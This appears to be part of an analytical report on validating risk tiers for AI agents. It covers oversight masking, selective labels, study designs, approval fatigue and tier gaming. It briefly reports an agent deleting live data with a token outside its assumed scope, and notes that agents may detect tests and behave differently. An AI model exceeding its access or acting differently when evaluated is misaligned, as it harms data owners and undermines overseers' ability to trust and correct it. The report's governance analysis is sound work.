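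Insurance claims would have gaps even if insurers released them. One policy may cover all of a company's agents, so the insurer might not know which agent caused a loss or how much people used it. Claims data would also leave out losses too small to claim and most near misses. Claims would be most useful for testing whether high-tier agents cause larger losses, because insurers investigate how much an incident cost.

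Company logs are the most promising source, but different companies hold different parts of the data. A model provider such as Anthropic can see how much people use its models. In a study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% had some human involvement. It also used Claude to rate the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, which is similar to tiering individual actions.

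The study didn't measure incidents, so it can't show whether the actions with high risk ratings led to more harm. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real. An agent that seemed to be trading cryptocurrency might have been running a simulation. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into sessions, or see whether a person later checks the agent's work. Its estimate of human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

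Anthropic has much better records for Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions in its own product. In later research, it analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These figures measure exposure well for one product, but Anthropic would still need to ask its customers whether the code later caused an outage.

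The organisation that deploys an agent has most of the missing information. It knows which tier the agent got, can check what its credentials allow and usually hears when something goes wrong. Few organisations have enough incidents to test the tiers on their own, so several would need to agree on definitions and pool their records, perhaps through an insurer or an industry body. They could start saving the original tiers and permissions now, before agreeing on anything else, because after an incident it would be hard to reconstruct what a reviewer had believed.

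## Separating a tier's accuracy from the effect of oversight

An accurate tier can look useless even when the records of tiers and incidents are complete. A high tier triggers extra controls, such as human approval, and if those controls work, they prevent many of the incidents that would have shown the tier was accurate.

The safest way to separate a tier's accuracy from the effect of oversight is to apply the high-tier controls to some randomly chosen low-tier agents, then compare them with high-tier agents under the same controls. But an operator may learn more by testing whether using tiers reduces harm more than spending the same effort some other way.

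### How good controls hide a good tier

Suppose that, without extra controls, 10% of high-tier agents and 2% of low-tier agents would cause an incident within a year. An organisation adds controls to the high tier only, and they prevent 90% of that tier's incidents.

| | Without extra controls | With controls on the high tier |
|---|---|---|
| High-tier incidents | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
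| Low-tier incidents | 16 of 800 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All incidents | 36 | 18 |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The organisation has halved its incidents, but its records now make the tiers look worse than guessing. If the controls had prevented 80% of high-tier incidents, both tiers would have had an incident rate of 2%, and the tiers would have seemed uninformative.

Someone who took the second column at face value might remove the controls, which would cause 18 more incidents a year. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in medicine. The developers of QRISK3, a tool that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, used data on people who weren't taking statins at the start. Some of them began taking statins later, so the tool's estimates are lower than the risk for someone who never takes statins. A doctor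 who mistakes these estimates for the risk without statins may treat too few people.

A model's AUC can fall because acting on its predictions helped. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple case with two groups of patients. If nobody was treated before and doctors now treat only the high-risk group, a fall in AUC means that the treatment helped, and a rise means that it did harm. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, then acting on it made no difference to outcomes. By the same logic, if a high tier implied a 10% incident rate and the rate was still 10% after the organisation added controls, the controls had no effect on it.

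Someone defending the tiers can explain away any failed prediction by claiming that oversight masked the true risk. If high-tier agents have an incident rate of 1%, their risk without controls could be 10% with controls that prevent 90% of incidents, 2% with controls that prevent half, or 1% with controls that do nothing. Incident counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Masking may explain part of the weak result for ING's risk rules, since approvers saw the scores. But Kapel and colleagues say every change needs at least two reviewers, so only the additional scrutiny of high-risk changes could have masked incidents. If that scrutiny prevented half of the high tier's incidents, correcting for this would raise the AUC only from 0.55 to about 0.61, by the earlier rough estimates. The rules would match the best fitted model only if the scrutiny had prevented more than three-quarters.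 This calculation leaves out any changes that approvers cancelled.

Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. The prediction looks correct, and the developers then retrain the model on that death. Similarly, putting agents in a high-risk tier could lead to the incidents the tier predicts if engineers then stopped maintaining those agents.

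### Agents that never launched

Controls change an agent's outcome, while rejecting the agent prevents anyone from observing its outcome, which is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

Suppose reviewers consider 100 high-tier agents, 10 of which would cause an incident if launched. They reject 40 agents, including 8 of those 10. The 60 agents they approve cause two incidents, a rate of 3.3%, so the tier looks a third as risky as it would have been without review. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls using only the accepted cases a "naive solution".

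Without further assumptions, the number of dangerous agents could be from 2, if all the rejected ones were harmless, to 42, if all of them were dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculate the same kind of bounds for agent runs whose outcomes can't be determined from the logs.

Researchers could narrow the range by comparing rejected agents with similar ones that launched. But reviewers also react to things nobody records, such as a shaky demonstration, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that researchers can't adjust for reasons they didn't observe. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when every reason is observed. For instance, if reviewers reject every agent that can move money without approval, researchers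 have no similar launched agent to compare with the rejected ones.

Differences between reviewers can help separate a tier's accuracy from the effect of oversight. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which would work roughly like this for agents. An organisation randomly assigns reviewers to proposals for new agents. A lenient reviewer approves 90 out of 100, and a strict one approves 70. Researchers take the lenient reviewer's 90 and remove the 20 with the highest risk scores. If the remaining 70 cause fewer incidents than the strict reviewer's 70, the scores identify dangerous agents better than that reviewer does. The method gives no information about the 10 agents that even the lenient reviewer rejected.

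For rejected agents, the organisation may have to rely on expert judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is clear and experts' guesses where treatment decisions have hidden it. Similarly, engineers who don't know a rejected agent's tier could judge what it would have done. Their guesses would be weak evidence if they made the same mistakes as the original reviewers about what the agent could access.

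### Five study designs

| Design | What it can reveal | Main assumption | Suitable for severe harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent scoring | Whether tiers rank risk under existing controls | Nobody acts on the hidden scores | Only if existing controls are strong |
| Random extra review of low-tier agents | Whether tiers differ under equal controls | Controls work about equally well in both tiers | Yes, because it only adds oversight |
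| Comparison around a cut-off | What the extra controls prevent for borderline agents | Agents on either side are otherwise alike | Yes, but incidents may be too few |
| Staged relaxation | The effect of removing a control | The groups would otherwise have followed similar trends | No |
| Simulated tests | What agents attempt without controls | Agents act as they would in real use | Yes |

In silent scoring, the organisation scores every new agent but hides the scores from reviewers for, say, a year, while they assign controls as before. This stops the tier from affecting the outcome. It doesn't measure the risk of agents without any controls, because a sensible reviewer will watch an agent that can delete a database even without a score. Hiding a warning of serious harm would also be hard to defend, so someone outside the review process should see the scores and be able to step in, even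 though each intervention removes an agent from the test.

Silent scoring can also help researchers estimate uncontrolled risk, because some agents with high hidden scores will get a control and others won't. Suppose 200 agents have high hidden scores and half of them handle payments. Without an approval step, 16% of the payment agents and 4% of the others would cause an incident, or 10% overall. Reviewers require approval for 80 of the payment agents and 20 of the others. The 100 agents without an approval step have an incident rate of only 6.4%, because most of them don't handle payments.

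Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, correct for this kind of bias by weighting. Each of the 20 payment agents without approval counts as five agents and each of the 80 others counts as 1.25, which brings the estimate back to 10%. The method assumes that researchers have recorded everything that affected both the reviewers' choices and the risk. It also needs some agents of each kind to have run without approval, so it fails if a high tier always triggers approval. Few people have tried such tests. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under a particular treatment, none of which had tested the accuracy of its predictions.

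Assigning extra review at random avoids withholding protection from anyone. In the masking example, the organisation could give the high-tier controls to a random sample of low-tier agents. If the controls prevented 90% of incidents there too, the sample's rate would be 0.2%, against 1% for the high tier, which restores the original five-to-one ratio. But if the controls prevented only half of low-tier incidents, both rates would again be 1%. Reviewers should therefore also record the harmful actions they stop. The sample must also be large, since detecting a difference between 0.2% and 1% takes about 1,460 deployments in each group by the earlier formula.

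Researchers can estimate the effect of oversight, without altering it for anyone, by comparing agents just above and below a cut-off. At ING, a change that scores 60 is high risk and one that scores 59 is medium, though the two are probably very similar. If changes just below the line had an incident rate of 3% and those just above it had 1%, the extra scrutiny would seem to prevent about two-thirds of incidents near the line. Researchers would learn little from this about changes that score 95. The comparison also fails if people adjust their answers to get a 59 and a faster approval.

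The method is poorly suited to existing agent schemes. ARC has no overall score that decides the high tier, and CBRA's product can take only 15 values. The scores nearest a cut-off of 25 are 24 and 27, which belong to quite different agents. An agent that scores 24 has one high factor and three medium ones, while an agent that scores 27 has three high factors and one low factor.

Staged relaxation removes a control from the least risky agents first and moves on to riskier ones only if incidents stay low. Meta did something similar when it relaxed RADAR's risk threshold, but Adams and colleagues describe this as a comparison over time, not a causal estimate. A better design would relax the control in different teams at different times, in random order, so that teams still waiting show what would have happened without the change. Relaxing controls this way is reasonable when mistakes do little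 harm and can be reversed, but it is unethical when the potential harm is severe, because the organisation would learn that it needed the control only after the harm occurred.

Existing logs can't fully replace this step. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive setting that is safe, because those logs can help them assess stricter settings. Logs from a strict setting can't be used to assess more permissive ones, because they don't contain what the agent would have done with more freedom.

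Simulated tests let researchers remove every control and watch what agents attempt, even when the real action would be disastrous. Researchers can also rerun a blocked action from a saved copy of the system, which gives better evidence than an expert's guess. But agents can sometimes tell that they are in a test and may then behave differently. A simulation can also reproduce the false assumptions it is meant to expose. If PocketOS had built one from the reviewer's belief that the agent could reach only staging, it would have left out the token the agent used to delete the live data.

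### Ranking risk and reducing harm

A validation study could test whether tiers rank agents by the risk they would pose without extra controls, or whether using the tiers reduces harm more than spending the same effort another way.

A tool can predict risk accurately even if using it leads to poor results. In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) tested PRISM, software that predicts which patients will need emergency hospital admission. They introduced it in random order across 32 general practices in Wales, with 230,099 patients.

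PRISM ranked patients very well. Before practices got the software, its four risk groups, from lowest to highest, averaged 0.06, 0.29, 1.07 and 3.48 emergency admissions per person per year. But introducing it increased emergency admissions by about 1% and costs by £76 per patient, and Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that it benefited patients or the health service.

The increase in admissions is uncertain because the direction of the effect in the two highest-risk groups depends on whether the analysis uses a log transformation. The trial also tested the software together with training and a payment scheme that rewarded practices for managing high-risk patients. Practices logged in to the software only about eight times each on average, and most printed lists of patients, chiefly for the payment scheme. Identifying high-risk patients apparently didn't lead to care that kept them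 out of hospital.

The highest-risk cases may also not benefit most from attention. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients. Similarly, a review that prevents 10% of incidents from an agent with a 10% risk would prevent 0.01 incidents on average, while a review that prevents 80% of incidents from an agent with a 2% risk would prevent 0.016.

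What else the organisation could do with the same money matters just as much. In the masking example, controls on the 200 high-tier agents prevented 18 of 36 incidents. If spending that money on narrowing the credentials of all 1,000 agents prevented 60% of incidents in both tiers, it would prevent about 22 without using the tiers. Similarly, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) models public programmes and finds that screening more people does more good than improving the predictions, except when the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

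The best test of the second question would be a randomised trial. Half of an organisation's departments would assign reviews by tier, and the other half would spend the same number of hours on reviews but assign them by a simple rule, such as reviewing agents with write access to live data. The researchers would compare total losses. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of trial for medical models, though *From algorithms to action* notes that such trials are slow and expensive.

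An easier version would randomise whether reviewers see the tier. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes this design for AI recommendations, including where a human must make the final decision. Every agent would still get a human review, so the trial could include agents that might do severe harm, as long as the organisation's ordinary review was already strict enough for them.

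An operator may care more about this second question because it pays for both the incidents and the reviews. It can also answer the question without knowing what its agents would do uncontrolled. The first question still matters to an organisation that wants to relax its controls or use its tiers in a new setting. Answering it also helps explain a disappointing trial, which could mean that the tiers are wrong, or that they are right but the controls do nothing.

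### Harms too rare to count

A critic could object that none of this works for the harms people fear most. Suppose high-tier agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and low-tier agents have a 1 in 50,000 chance. Detecting that difference would require observing about 147,000 deployments in each tier for a year. About 18 catastrophes would be expected in that time, so nobody should run the study. Good controls on the agents would make the difference even harder to detect.

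That objection is correct about direct validation. Researchers usually respond by dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps they can test separately. If tests find that an agent attempts a dangerous command in 1 in 1,000 runs, an automatic check misses 1 in 100 of those commands, and backups fail 1 time in 100, the chance of permanent loss is 1 in 10 million per run. Researchers can test all three steps in simulation or rehearsals without real loss. They could then see whether high-tier agents attempt more dangerous commands than low-tier agents, or have weaker protection against them.

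Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the check and the backups fail independently. Suppose a shared fault, such as an overly broad token, disables both 1 time in 1,000. The chance of permanent loss is then about 11 times higher. PocketOS had this kind of fault, because its most recent backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed the fault.

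Smaller incidents also provide indirect evidence. If high-tier agents lose a few files more often than low-tier agents under the same controls, they may be more likely to lose a whole database. But this inference holds only if small and large failures have similar causes. An agent that often sends badly worded emails isn't necessarily more likely to give an attacker control of a payment system.

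## How wrong tiers misdirect oversight

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 deployments, 20 of which would cause an incident within a year. Its reviewers have time to examine 100 thoroughly, and they prevent 80% of the incidents those 100 would cause. The number of incidents they prevent depends on which 100 they examine.

| How the organisation picks 100 deployments | Incident-causing ones among them | Incidents prevented |
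|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.6 |
| A ranking with 28% of failures in the top tenth | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| A ranking with 60% of failures in the top tenth | 12 | 9.6 |
| A perfect ranking | 20 | 16 |

Meta's older change risk model achieved the 28%. Adams and colleagues give the 60% as an illustration of what Meta optimises its current Diff Risk Score to do, not as a test result. Both figures concern code changes, and nobody has shown that an agent tier can rank deployments this well.

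Now suppose the organisation labels 720 deployments high risk, which could happen if one high score is enough to put a deployment in that tier. If the reviewers spread the same effort evenly, each deployment gets about a seventh of a thorough review. If this reduced review stops a seventh as many failures, the reviewers prevent 2.2 incidents when all 20 dangerous deployments are in the tier. If the tier holds only 72% of them, the reviewers prevent 1.6, the same number as if they had picked deployments to review at random.

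Short reviews may work better than this, since the first few minutes often reveal the obvious problems. If a quick look at an agent's credentials stopped 48% of failures, spreading the effort would match the 60% ranking. So a wide high tier isn't always wasteful, but it relies on reviewers staying careful when most agents carry the same warning.

### When most agents are high risk

At 100 thorough reviews a year, the reviewers would need more than seven years for all 720 deployments. They can let the queue grow, shorten the reviews or routinely approve most requests. Adams and colleagues report a similar queue at Meta, where some large groups had thousands of code changes awaiting review.

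Approval queues can also make changes riskier. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reports in its guidance *Streamlining change approval* that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows teams down. It found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes, and it found that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes, which are more likely to fail. This evidence comes from ordinary software, and companies that already had many failures may have added approvals in response. But agents could easily have a similar problem, because a team that expects to wait four months for each approval has a good reason to request every permission it might ever need at once.

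Approval boards can also approve nearly everything. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers over a million IT changes that financial firms made in 2019. It found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none all year. Teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, so these approval rates don't prove that the boards were careless. Still, about 2,600 major changes caused incidents.

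Delaying harmless agents also costs money. At least 700 of the 720 high-tier deployments in the example wouldn't cause an incident that year. If each deployment is worth $1,000 a month and its review delays it by three months, the delays cost about $2.2 million. Since the thinly spread reviews prevent at most 2.2 incidents, the average incident would have to cost about $1 million to justify the delays.

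### How people approve agents' actions

A high tier often requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but recent evidence on coding agents suggests that many people approve them without paying much attention.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so this alone doesn't show that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

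Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they'd had something to lose. But that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as sessions went on, because they had just as little to lose at the start.

Approving commands differs from reviewing deployments, but the experiment suggests how much oversight depends on reviewers' attention. If the reviewers in the allocation example followed the 60% ranking but stopped only 13.6% of the failures they met, they would prevent 1.6 incidents, the same number as careful reviewers who chose deployments at random.

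In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, so approval may be least reliable for the most autonomous agents, which need it most. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reported, though people usually don't overstate their own carelessness.

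Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

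People may be more attentive when they face fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

Approval habits also make it harder to correct a tier later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An organisation might move an agent to a lower tier after 500 approvals in a row, but those approvals are not evidence about the agent if the reviewer would have approved anything.

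### When a dangerous agent gets a low tier

A low tier usually means less monitoring, so an organisation that sets a tier too low is also less likely to discover the mistake.

Suppose an organisation's high-tier agents cause 10 incidents a year and its low-tier agents also cause 10. Staff notice 9 of the high-tier incidents but only 2 of the low-tier ones. If the organisation divides next year's monitoring in proportion to recorded incidents, 82% goes to the high tier. Staff then notice even fewer low-tier incidents, so the tiers look correct in the records.

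There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with agents, because nobody recorded the relevant failures. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that high-tier deployments end up with safeguards suited to low-tier uses, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment, but it gives no figures.

When an AI system loses its high-risk tier, public records of its safeguards can disappear too. US federal agencies must apply safeguards such as testing and monitoring to "high-impact" uses of AI, a category that covers AI systems in general, not just agents. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection decided an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk management information it had already published. If the tool later causes harm, the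 public will have more trouble finding out which safeguards it once had.

### Different risks under one label

The wide high tier in the allocation example has an average incident rate of 2.8%. It could consist of 100 deployments that cause 12 incidents (12%) and 620 that cause 8 (1.3%). Reviewers who see only the word "high" can't tell the two groups apart. If they could examine the riskier 100 first, they would prevent 9.6 incidents instead of 2.2.

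The organisation only needs to rank agents within the high tier, not add more tiers. The TrustX framework already collects up to twelve scores for each agent. Reviewers could use these to choose where to start, though nobody has tested whether that order would predict incidents. Kapel and colleagues similarly recommend treating predictions about IT changes at ING as a ranking rather than a yes-or-no alarm, and warn that low precision can cause alert fatigue.

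A single tier can also hide differences between users. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between development activities. A company that gives its coding agent one tier therefore puts developers who check each step in the same category as those who check almost nothing.

### Agents that outgrow their tiers

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls it "authority drift" when an agent gains new powers, such as a broader credential, while its model and code stay the same.

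The tools also change. Many agents connect to outside tools through servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked 19,099 of these servers in the official registry over 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. If an agent uses five servers and their entries change independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one entry will change within 30 days.

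Many of these changes are probably trivial, since only 3.3% of servers changed their description in 30 days. But the registry misses some important changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool starts doing something different. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools directly and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

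None of these studies of agent tools measures how often a change made an agent more dangerous. Similarly, the FCA found that most of the banks and other financial firms it studied didn't effectively track changes by their suppliers, even though such changes caused 22% of the supplier incidents reported to it in 2019.

### Describing an agent to get a lower tier

If a high tier means months of delay, teams have a reason to describe their agents in ways that avoid that tier. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian consider how companies could reduce their obligations under the EU AI Act while following the letter of the law in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). One way is to add a human reviewer so that a system seems less autonomous, even if the reviewer does little to reduce the risk.

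Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of companies doing this under the Act so far, and they support their predictions with cases from other fields. For instance, Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US rules, which meant looser environmental requirements.

Teams can use the same tactic with agent tiers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's method (CBRA), a payments agent that scores 2 for criticality and 3 each for autonomy, permission and impact has a risk score of 54 (2 × 3 × 3 × 3). If the team adds an approval step, the autonomy score could fall to 1 and the risk score to 18. The agent would then be rated medium under either set of cut-offs described earlier, even if the approver clicks "yes" every time.

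The team could also split the agent in two. One agent decides on payments but can't send them, and scores 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 12. The other sends whatever the first one decides, and scores 2 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 18. Together they do everything the original did, but each is now in the medium tier. The TrustX framework's rule for groups of agents would put both in the high tier only if the team declares that they belong together.

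Real reclassifications are hard to interpret. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI uses or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The timing looks suspicious, but an office assistant may well not belong in the high tier. Agencies sometimes move tools the other way, as when Homeland Security's July update moved an airport security agency's tool called "Answer Engine" into the high-impact category.

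Some wrong tiers are honest mistakes. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found that practitioners often misclassified AI systems under the EU AI Act because its article on prohibited practices describes actions and outcomes instead of system features.

### The case for coarse tiers

Even a weak tier can be useful because assigning it takes so little time. If a tiering form takes half an hour and a thorough review takes 20 hours, tiering 1,000 deployments takes as long as 25 reviews. An organisation with time for 125 reviews could skip the forms, choose deployments at random and prevent 2 incidents. If it tiered the deployments first, it would have time for 100 reviews. With a ranking only as good as ING's rules, whose high tier was about 1.7 times as risky as average, those reviews would prevent about 2.7 incidents. But this advantage disappears if the organisation puts 720 deployments in the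 high tier and treats them all alike.

Tiers are also easy to explain. If a team learns that its agent is high risk because it can write to the payments database, the team can remove that permission or argue that the agent needs it. If the team instead gets a score of 0.83 from a complicated model, it is much harder to know what to change or dispute. Kapel and colleagues say that banks must be able to trace and audit decisions to approve changes, so opaque models are unsuitable even when they perform well. They suggest low, medium and high risk levels so that banks can handle low-risk changes automatically and send the riskiest ones to experts.

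A tier can help people choose controls even if it doesn't predict incidents. Reid and colleagues sort systems of interacting agents by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules, or there is no central authority. This helps an operator see which controls it can apply itself and which depend on others.

Finally, tiering forces an organisation to make an inventory of its agents, because it can't tier agents it doesn't know it has. The inventory may still be poor. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 federal agencies' early AI inventories. But GAO could find those errors only because the inventories existed, and Homeland Security's critics could question its downgrades because they could compare its inventory with the previous version.

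### Correcting tiers in use

An organisation can keep coarse tiers and still correct many of their errors. It could set aside 10 of its 100 reviews for randomly chosen low-tier agents. With the 60% ranking, this would allow at most about one extra incident a year. The 10 reviews would have only about a 9% chance of including an agent that was going to cause an incident, so reviewers would do better to check whether each agent's form describes it correctly. If 20% of low-tier forms understate what the agent can access, 10 reviews have an 89% chance of including at least one such form.

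Organisations should also reconsider an agent's tier when the agent changes, as Liu and colleagues recommend. But reviewing every change would recreate the queue for reviewers. If 1,000 agents each used five outside servers, changes to registry entries alone could trigger about 470 reviews a month. *AgentRiskBOM* proposes keeping a versioned record of each agent's authority. Before a new version goes live, software compares its record with the previous one and flags changes such as a destructive new tool, a broader credential or disabled logging. Reviewers can ignore the rest.

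Downgrades need a written reason, and the organisation should keep the old record. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that a written justification is "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet".

Expiry dates help with changes that nobody declares. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents and their users, describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions for granting them have changed. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about 20% of the known servers whose tool descriptions changed next, and about 10% once new servers are included. He recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

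Renewals can become routine approvals too, so it would help if an agent's credentials expired along with its tier. A forgotten agent would then lose its access instead of keeping it under an outdated tier. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) go further in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arguing that systems should authorise each action separately instead of relying on broad permission granted in advance. This would make an outdated tier less dangerous, but software would have to make most of the decisions, because people asked to approve every action would go back to clicking through prompts.

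Organisations could also publish the incident rate for each tier. The FCA's review shows how useful this can be, although it compares types of IT change rather than tiers of AI agents. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Major changes were riskier than average even though they generally got more scrutiny. But they made up only about 7% of changes and caused about 19% of incidents. A firm that watched only major changes would have missed about four-fifths of incidents.

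Each published incident rate for agents should come with the number of deployments, the number of incidents and the amount of use, because a rate based on three incidents can double by chance. Teams may also report fewer incidents if managers judge them by these rates, so someone outside the team should count the incidents.
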